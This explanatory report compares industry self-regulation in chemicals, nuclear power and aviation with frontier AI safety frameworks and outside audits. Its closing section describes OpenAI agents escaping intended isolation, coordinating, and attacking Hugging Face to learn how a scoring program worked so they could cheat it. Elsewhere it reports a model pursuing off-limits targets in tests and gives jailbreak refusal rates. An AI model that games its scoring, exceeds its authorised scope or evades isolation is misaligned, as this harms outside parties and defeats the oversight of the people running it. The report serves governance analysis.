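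Members of Responsible Care polluted more than comparable firms when the scheme began. This need not count against the scheme, since companies with a pollution problem have the most to learn from others. But in the simpler analysis, members then improved more slowly than non-members. In a stricter analysis, which allowed for fixed differences between firms, members still improved more slowly, but the difference was not statistically significant. King and Lenox therefore warn against concluding that the scheme made members worse, but are more confident that it didn't help.

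The industry's total toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly half over the period, but members improved at much the same rate after 1990 as before, while non-members began improving faster. King and Lenox suggest that the scheme may have drawn the attention of campaigners and others towards companies outside it, in which case it changed non-members' behaviour more than members'. The association could easily have presented the industry-wide fall as a success.

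Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought this evidence did not settle the question. Few firms joined or left after 1990, so the stricter analysis had few cases to draw on. It also relied on figures for each plant's yearly change in output, which companies reported inconsistently. For a 20% cut in output, a company might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

Their own study also handled self-selection differently. A company decides whether to join for all its plants at once, and the decision may depend on conditions at only some of them. For example, if local pressure forces a company to clean up its New Jersey plant, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper because the company has already done some of the work. If it joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Researchers can use such cases to estimate how membership affects a plant's pollution.

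The method assumes that the clean-up in New Jersey doesn't directly make it easier to cut pollution in Louisiana. This is questionable, since companies can copy a successful improvement from one plant to another. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested the assumption statistically, but such tests can't rule out every link.

In an early version of the study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no average reduction in pollution per employee at members' plants, and in some analyses an increase of 7–9% in toxicity-weighted air pollution. The version published in 2013 covered more plants and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so this increase would cancel roughly four years of cuts. The difference between the versions suggests that the estimate depends on the sample and the method, but neither version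 found that the scheme reduced pollution.

Responsible Care may have done more to prevent accidents than to reduce pollution. Estimates for 1988 to 2001 range from 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents a year per 100 member plants, depending on the statistical method. This may be because an explosion damages the whole industry's reputation in a way that routine releases don't, which gave members more reason to help one another prevent accidents.

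### Adding outside auditors

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs sanctions administered by "informed outsiders". In 2002 the association announced that every member would need certification from an independent, accredited firm, a requirement it introduced in 2005. The auditors visit a company's headquarters and some of its plants, and the company must renew its certificate every three years. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a federal report credited King and Lenox's research with a direct role in the programme's reform.

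*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compared how members' and non-members' emissions changed once certification became compulsory and found no statistically discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison for 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents.

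The benefit may have come too late for these studies to measure. Members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits, so the data cover only three years in which every member should have had a certificate. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), a preliminary draft, found signs of lower emissions among members in 2009 and 2010, but not in earlier years.

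Another, simpler explanation is that the auditors check whether a company has a system for setting environmental goals and working towards them, but the company chooses the goals. A chemical company could therefore pass its audit with high emissions, whereas Gujarat's auditors measured the pollution itself.

By then, the scheme could also add less to what the law already required. Vidovic and colleagues report that laws and regulations covered 75% of Responsible Care's original activities in 2002, up from 13% in 1988.

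### Aircraft engineers who work for the manufacturer and the state

In aviation, the state sets binding safety requirements and lets manufacturers' employees check compliance with many of them. Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design. The manufacturer proposes how it will show that the design meets each requirement, then carries out the tests and calculations. The FAA decides which results to review itself and which to delegate. An engineer with delegated authority can approve a result on the FAA's behalf while employed by the manufacturer.

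Congress has allowed such delegation for decades, partly because the alternative is expensive. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that ending it would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. Airline travel became much safer while the practice was in use, so delegation doesn't always lead to bad designs.

The terms of delegation changed in the 2000s, however. Previously, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who dealt with it directly. Under the new arrangement, called organization designation authorization, the FAA authorised a unit within the company, and the company selected the unit's members and managed their work. Boeing received its authorisation in 2009, and its unit grew to about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that supervised it had about 45.

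### How the checks failed on the 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus, and wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly it without expensive simulator training. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without any command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, so one faulty reading could trigger it repeatedly.

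The House transportation committee's 2020 report, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, describes how information failed to reach the FAA. In 2013, Boeing employees worried that presenting the MCAS software as a new function would mean more certification work and more pilot training. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and an engineer authorised to act for the FAA agreed. In a simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the outcome catastrophic. FAA guidance assumed that a pilot would react within four seconds. At least four engineers with delegated authority knew about the result, but none reported it to the FAA.

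Boeing later made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. The FAA officials who decided on pilot training didn't know about the change when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate.

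A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. In December, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a software fix. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft only after most other countries had done so. Poor information from Boeing can explain much of what happened before the first crash, but not the FAA's decision to wait afterward.

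The engineers' position within Boeing helps explain their silence. They had a legal duty to represent the FAA, but their Boeing managers controlled their pay and careers. Of the engineers with delegated authority who responded to a 2016 internal survey, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to make this kind of silence a crime for compliance directors.

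### The 2020 reform and what followed

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA must now approve each new member of a manufacturer's unit and assign its own staff to advise them. Managers who interfere with the unit's work face civil penalties, and the law protects manufacturers' employees who report safety problems. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate approval of a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will respond.

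These changes address the specific failures on the MAX, but Boeing still employs the engineers. An expert panel required by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions on pay and layoffs. Some employees also doubted that they could report problems safely.

A month before the report, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not put back four bolts. The National Transportation Safety Board (2025) blamed inadequate training and oversight at Boeing, and found that the FAA had failed to deal effectively with repeated problems of the same kind. The fault was in production rather than design, so it doesn't show that the new certification rules failed.

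This time the FAA grounded the affected aircraft within a day. It also stopped Boeing from increasing production of the MAX, a limit it did not relax until October 2025. Slower production costs a manufacturer money but doesn't close it, so the limit was the kind of intermediate step that an enforcement pyramid relies on. The FAA had also taken back the final safety check on each new MAX in 2019, and let Boeing resume some of these checks only in September 2025.

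### What differed between the industries

| | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers from one firm's accident | All owners, through shared payouts and new rules | All firms, mainly through their reputation | Mostly Boeing and its customers |
| What the regulator could do | Inspect independently and close a plant | Enforce pollution law, but not the industry's code | Refuse or withdraw approval, but with poor information |
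| Pressure from other firms | Grades, rankings, letters to boards, referral to the NRC | Expulsion, never used | No industry body with this role |
| How bad news travelled | Outside inspectors told the chief executive | Companies reported on themselves | Engineers depended on Boeing's managers |

Chemical companies had shared exposure too, so it can't explain INPO's better reputation by itself. The type of exposure probably matters more. A nuclear owner could face a bill for another company's accident, whereas a chemical company mainly risked a worse public image. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect an industry's image without reducing pollution.

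Formal power isn't enough either. The FAA could have refused to certify the MAX, a stronger sanction than any INPO has, but it lacked the information it needed. The NRC has its own inspectors at every plant, so it can check what a company tells it and act on a warning from INPO. A regulator that relies on the industry for most of its information is much less able to do this.

The size of the membership may also matter. INPO has 27 members, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, while the chemical association had about 180 very different ones. A chief executive can follow the performance of 26 other companies and put pressure on the worst. With only three industries to compare and at least these differences between them, nobody can say how much each difference contributed.

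Changes under way in nuclear power will test how far INPO depends on the NRC. In March 2026 the NRC voted for a leaner oversight programme that, with other recent and proposed changes, cuts routine inspection hours by 38%. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) justifies this partly by the plants' improved performance since 2000, much as some people cited better audits to justify cutting the budget of America's accounting watchdog. Ho Nieh of the NRC has also defended fewer inspections by citing the industry's own safety culture, and said that the agency had delegated some of its authority, "so to speak", to INPO. But new companies are developing reactors, and according to E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, Nieh was still discussing whether they would join INPO.

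## Developers' own safety frameworks

Each frontier developer writes its own safety framework, judges whether it has complied and rewrites the text when it chooses. Responsible Care, by contrast, gave about 180 chemical companies a single code. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, and the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

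In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would let both their own staff and outsiders test models before release, and would protect the models from theft. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies each promised to publish a framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Both sets of promises were voluntary, so a company that broke one mainly risked its reputation.

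### The parts of a framework

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model's developer needs stronger protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one where a model could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. The policy's other thresholds concern new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, models that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and models that could automate research.

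The developer then has to test whether a model has reached a threshold, which is difficult. If a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the prompts that bring it out, which researchers call the problem of elicitation. A pass can be ambiguous too. Anthropic (2026) says its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But those tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

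When a model reaches a threshold, the framework calls for safeguards. Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons include classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. The safeguards also include security controls to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether the safeguards are good enough. They then report the decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors. The board and the trust must approve the decision only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other developers' models already pose.

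METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists which of these parts appear in 12 companies' policies. (METR is a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities.) All 12 cover accountability and how the company will update the policy. Nine cover how often the company tests its models, eight include conditions for halting development, and seven cover elicitation. Meta's policy has all five elements, while xAI's has only accountability and updates. The count doesn't distinguish strong clauses from weak ones, so a promise to halt development under almost any circumstances would count the same as a promise with generous exceptions.

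### Three current texts

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical during development, OpenAI must also minimise the risks of that development, even if it does not plan to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards to require.

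Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) covers the models of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. The framework relies on Critical Capability Levels, and Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies some safeguards before a model reaches one. In April 2026 the company added a second type of level, Tracked Capability Levels, in certain domains. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judges the new version an improvement, partly because it raises a security standard, but calls the governance section thin and says the framework still depends on internal judgement.

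| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Four, covering weapons, sabotage and automated research | High and Critical | Critical levels, with tracked levels in some domains |
| Effect of reaching one | Planned safeguards; a duty to delay only in certain competitive situations | No deployment at High, and safeguards during development at Critical, until OpenAI judges the risk sufficiently minimised | Safeguards, some of them applied before the threshold |
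| Who judges | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | Google DeepMind |
| Outsiders | Must review some risk reports | Experts advise | Limited external accountability |

Anthropic's framework is the most detailed about procedure, and OpenAI's has the firmer rule about stopping. But OpenAI's rule has an exception, because in April 2025 the company reserved the right to "adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025).

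### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic used to have a firm rule, which its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The policy grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic detailed the levels for its existing and next models but left the higher ones mostly undefined, hoping to define them later.

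Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced this approach. The policy now has one list of safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its competitors do, and a more demanding list that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the second list unilaterally.

Anthropic's policy still requires it to delay some models, but only those it calls "highly capable", meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs.

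These conditions will rarely be met. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. That makes a clear lead hard to prove, and a single careless competitor removes the other duty. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it may still pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but outsiders cannot hold it to a pause that is optional.

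Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. The first is that the tests were ambiguous. Anthropic had expected that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. The second is that the American government had come to put competitiveness ahead of safety. The third is that no company could meet the highest requirements by itself. For example, a report by the research institute RAND describes the security needed to stop the most capable states from stealing a model as "currently not possible".

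These reasons rest on an argument about collective action. If one developer pauses to build safeguards and the others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that a pause by a leading developer would not influence its rivals or the government. Anthropic originally justified the policy on the opposite assumption, that a good example would start a "race to the top". The company still claims some success in this, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months. The new argument also supports what a company with investors would want to do anyway, which is a reason to examine it closely.

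The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, giving his personal view in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), replies that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily have taken the policy for a binding promise.

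Karnofsky is right about the text, but his defence also shows how weakly the pledge constrained Anthropic. A promise to pause matters most when competitors are not pausing, and Anthropic had reserved the right to withdraw its promise in that situation. The Seoul commitments, which Anthropic had signed, contained no exception for competitors' behaviour.

GovAI views the changes more favourably. It thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow, and says the net effect depends on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how other companies react.

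The new policy weakened Anthropic's duty to act but added duties to plan and report. Anthropic must publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals and grade its own progress. Every three to six months, it must also publish a Risk Report explaining why the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks. At least 200 employees receive the full version, so many people inside the company could object if the public version were misleading. The policy is now more like the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, which requires companies to write a plan but not to follow it.

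Anthropic must seek outside review of a Risk Report only if a model is "highly capable" and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. The company itself judges whether a model is highly capable. Since April 2026, however, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review at any time, and it must approve the choice of reviewer.

The definition of "highly capable" therefore matters, and it has changed twice since February. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Doubling means two years of progress in one. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to using nine times as much computing power, a year at the doubled rate would be equivalent to using 81 times as much (9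 × 9).

In July, Anthropic added that steady progress would not count as crossing the threshold, even if only AI tools were keeping it steady. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its usual speed without AI tools, but they kept it at normal speed, the tools would have doubled the rate and the threshold would still not be crossed. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should detect runaway acceleration, which would be absent in this case. That is defensible, but Anthropic made the change only months after admitting that it was getting harder to rule out an earlier, lower threshold for automated research.

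### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI's firmer rule had its first serious test in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that an unreleased model, Astra, had done so well in recent tests that the company could not rule out the Critical level. Astra was not involved in the break-in.

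OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the classification on 1 September. A model counts as Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. When experts set it to work on hardened targets, it broke out of a browser and gained full control of an operating system. These published examples cover only a few systems, while the first condition requires "many",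 so OpenAI doesn't seem to have read the definition narrowly to keep Astra below the threshold.

The framework required OpenAI to minimise the risks of developing such a model. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and delayed a large training run for later versions until 28 August. It is uncertain how much of this was due to the framework, because OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for stronger safeguards.

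The rule itself has a timing weakness, because it applies once a model reaches Critical, but OpenAI can discover that only by testing. If Astra had the ability weeks before the August tests, OpenAI continued developing it during those weeks without the protections the rule requires.

Before release, the framework also required OpenAI to minimise the risk of outsiders misusing the model. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% got past Astra's own refusals, though further classifiers and account checks might have stopped them. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went after off-limits targets in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It then released Astra, which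 was the most capable model it had broadly deployed, according to the system card (OpenAI, 2026).

On this account, OpenAI did what its framework required. But OpenAI also wrote the requirement, ran the tests and decided that the results were sufficient. Its announcement gives no pass mark for either test, so an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI would also have called a refusal rate of 85% "sufficient".

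OpenAI's original framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, was more specific. It required the company to grade the risk that remained after safeguards were applied to each model. OpenAI could deploy a model only if the grade was "medium" or lower, and develop it further only if the grade was "high" or lower. Astra might also have passed this test, since the grade took safeguards into account, but critics would have had a definite grade to dispute.

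OpenAI was also changing the framework while applying it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

OpenAI has since announced mostly stricter measures. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access. It has also introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and has held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because meeting its standards required more time. The same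 document says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions.

### Have companies followed their frameworks?

In October 2024 Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy. It had found four shortcomings:

- It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced some of the tests named in the policy without updating the policy.
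- Some tests left out basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step.
- Tests in one area were not designed to provide the required safety margin, which was meant to trigger action well before a model became dangerous.

Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. Publishing them was unusually candid, and a three-day delay hardly matters. But Anthropic responded to the late tests and the missing margin by loosening its rules. It extended the testing interval to six months, and it dropped the specific margin requirement because nobody could yet predict the right margin with confidence. It described a change in its own practice only for the elicitation problem, where it said it would keep track of such gaps.

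Anthropic made a similar change in May 2025, when it narrowed the security standard for its third safety level. The standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state, and the new version extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders, on the grounds that theft by an employee contributed little to the risks the standard addressed. Anthropic first used that level's safeguards the same month.

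Anthropic's current policy requires an outside firm to check about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. By design, this check does not cover whether the results were safe. Responsible Care's audits had the same limitation.

The Roadmap goals are more concrete. One was to build an internal method that finds ways around Anthropic's biological weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, after doing its own comparison of its automated system with the outsiders' findings between April and September. Another goal only required Anthropic to launch some ambitious security projects, so the company could meet it without making anything more secure.

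Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August at least makes its argument about dangerous goals easier for critics to examine. It divides the argument into numbered claims, for example that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, and lists the ways the argument could be wrong. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that METR questioned the method of a Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low.

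Companies may follow their frameworks without becoming safer as a result. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop better classifiers, and that some other companies have since adopted similar ones, but a company might have built them anyway to avoid a scandal. All the leading developers have frameworks, so there is no obvious comparison group. The recent delays don't show whether frameworks make a difference either. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei described as a voluntary step towards a higher standard and not a response to an incident. The delay is good evidence that the company will make some sacrifices for safety, but weak evidence that the written policy made it do so.

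### Who writes the yardstick

Other forms of governance have relied heavily on developers' safety frameworks. Legislators who knew too little to prescribe safeguards could require companies to write a framework, which leading companies already knew how to do. Auditors need stated criteria, and a framework provides them.

An auditor who checks a company only against its own framework can reward low standards. If one developer promises to test its models every three months and is three days late, while another promises to test every six months and is on time, the auditor would report a breach only at the first, even though it tests almost twice as often. Anthropic moved from the first position to the second when it changed its testing interval.

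None of the three frameworks needs outside approval, unlike a logging company's plan in the Congo Basin or the company rules that Braithwaite proposed.

Making a framework legally binding could encourage companies to promise less, because failing to meet any ambitious commitment could become a violation. A company can avoid this risk by keeping its ambitions in one document and its legal commitments in another. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal requirements, and OpenAI has published a *Frontier Governance Framework* alongside its Preparedness Framework. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode criticises Anthropic's compliance document as the weaker of its two, and says it contains nothing binding on models that the company uses only internally. Amodei answered Calvin's wider criticisms by listing steps Anthropic had taken to its own disadvantage, such as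 supporting California's law and delaying a model called Mythos.

Competition could push these standards in either direction. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor that adopts a clearly better safeguard at reasonable cost, while OpenAI's exception allows it to relax its requirements when a competitor is careless. Competition is more likely to raise standards if outsiders can compare them, as campaigners could with Chile's forestry schemes. AI frameworks are hard to compare because they use different thresholds and tests, and their texts change several times a year. Anthropic's framework had five versions between February and July 2026.

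Companies can use a framework to prepare the way for law, or to argue that law is unnecessary because they already do what it would require. Anthropic has mostly done the former. Its policy says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety case and whether that case is adequate, and Amodei has called for legislation that would let regulators block dangerous training and releases. However, Anthropic also shared a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz considered the bill stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and doubted that it was better than passing no bill.

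## What an outside audit of a frontier developer involves

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to test whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons before releasing the model. Outsiders can test the model themselves, audit the company's practices or verify that the company kept its promise.

In a model test, outsiders themselves try to get the model to help with a weapon. They usually have access only to the model, through the same kind of interface that customers use, sometimes with the safety filters off. They can say whether they found a dangerous ability in the time they had, but they can miss one that their prompts failed to bring out. They learn nothing about the company's other models.

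In an audit of practices, outsiders examine how the company ran its own tests and whether anyone with authority acted on the results. They read internal documents, test logs and records of decisions, and they interview staff. They can conclude that the company manages the risk competently, but they can miss problems in files they didn't sample and anything staff hide. Even a well-run company can also build a model that is dangerous in a way nobody thought to test for.

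To verify compliance, outside auditors compare the evidence with the written requirements, clause by clause. They can conclude, for example, that the company ran the promised tests before the release. But existing laws mostly require developers to have a safety policy while specifying little of its content, so a compliance check largely tests whether a company kept its own promises, even if those promises were modest.

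### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme that combines all three activities. Its contributors come from more than 20 organisations. Some of these, including METR and Apollo Research, already test models and would probably get more work under the scheme, so they have an interest in its adoption.

The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They would apply to developers whose models are at most a year behind the best, and mainly to those that keep their model weights private. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Otherwise an auditor could correctly find that the public chatbot is well protected while a riskier model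 runs inside the company with fewer controls.

The scheme has four "AI Assurance Levels". The costs are rough estimates, and the dates for the two highest levels assume that large investments begin soon.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; some internal documents; the company's written statements | $300,000–600,000 | Now |
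| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals; samples of training logs; safety and security files; staff in several departments | $1 million or more | 2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | All models in full; any system, decision or employee | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections of buildings | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

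The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At level 1, auditors accept most of the company's statements. At level 2, they gather their own evidence but assume that their samples are representative and that the company isn't deceiving them. Level 3 should expose most concealment if the monitoring equipment works and at least one auditor is honest and competent. Level 4 uses methods from arms control and should work even against a rich and determined cheat. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2, in the near term, for the most advanced developers.

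An auditor checking a company's claim that it protects its model weights against theft first has to determine which thieves the claim covers, since one of Anthropic's security standards, for example, leaves out sophisticated insiders. Brundage and colleagues don't work through the example of a company that claims only to stop criminal gangs and ordinary employees, but their descriptions of the levels imply roughly the following.

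- At level 1, the auditor reads the company's description of its security and talks to the people in charge. This might expose an obvious contradiction, such as a rule that two people must approve any copying of the weights when only one person has that job. Otherwise the auditor can say only that nothing contradicted the claim.
- At level 2, the auditor also interviews engineers, studies past incidents and samples the access records. The records might show that 40 employees can copy the weights, although company policy allows ten. A badly protected server outside the sample would escape notice.
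- At level 3, the auditor checks every important security control directly and keeps watching, so an unexplained new copy of the weights should show up. But a thief who had tampered with the monitoring system could still get away with it.
- At level 4, several independent teams inspect the data centres at short notice, take sample hardware apart to look for tampering and offer rewards to employees who report a theft.

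Even level 4 can't rule out a method that nobody has thought of. Brundage and colleagues point out that an employee could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

The auditors would need supervision too. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work, withdraw accreditation from bad ones, and write standards for a government to approve. One way to inspect an audit is to give a second auditor the same access and compare their conclusions. This resembles the surprise re-checks in Gujarat, but it would be slower and require the developer to open its systems to another team. Brundage and colleagues also suggest letting several governments appoint and remove the body's directors, which would make it harder for one government to replace most of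 them at once, as happened at the accounting board.

### Tests and reviews before the summer of 2026

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access to a model than an ordinary customer. The main exceptions included two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Some developers also let government testers read internal documents and a model's written reasoning. According to Brundage and colleagues, the two bodies found safety problems before release that the developers then fixed. But developers take part voluntarily, and most governments struggle to recruit and keep enough skilled people.

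METR started on much weaker terms when it tested GPT-4 and Claude. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* insists that these tests were not audits. METR had too little access for a proper evaluation, a confidentiality agreement gave it no right to publish its findings, and nobody had formally agreed to consider them before releasing the models.

By 2025, METR could ask developers for more information. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR describes testing GPT-5 before release and having OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist". The answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. Testers often need such help because only the developer knows, for example, whether something in the model's training would distort the results. However, METR was still relying on OpenAI to answer accurately.

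Since October 2025, METR has also published reviews of the reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk. For the first review, Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal material, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. Brundage and colleagues count this among the first level 1 audits, though three contributors to their paper work for METR.

A later review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, covers a part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that relied heavily on private evidence, including internal tests and a survey of how staff used the models. METR assessed whether the report gave enough information to support its main claims, but not whether Anthropic had good reason to leave the private evidence out, so the review does not settle whether the public has seen enough of it.

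### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. OpenAI then let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigate the agents' behavior. Their findings appeared in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but invited them back to clear up questions and then to fill gaps in the data. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

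About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for ways to cheat the program that scored the test. They seem to have attacked the company mainly to learn how that program worked.

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. An auditor who tested only OpenAI's public products would never have examined that model. In January, Brundage and colleagues had warned against limiting audits to public products.

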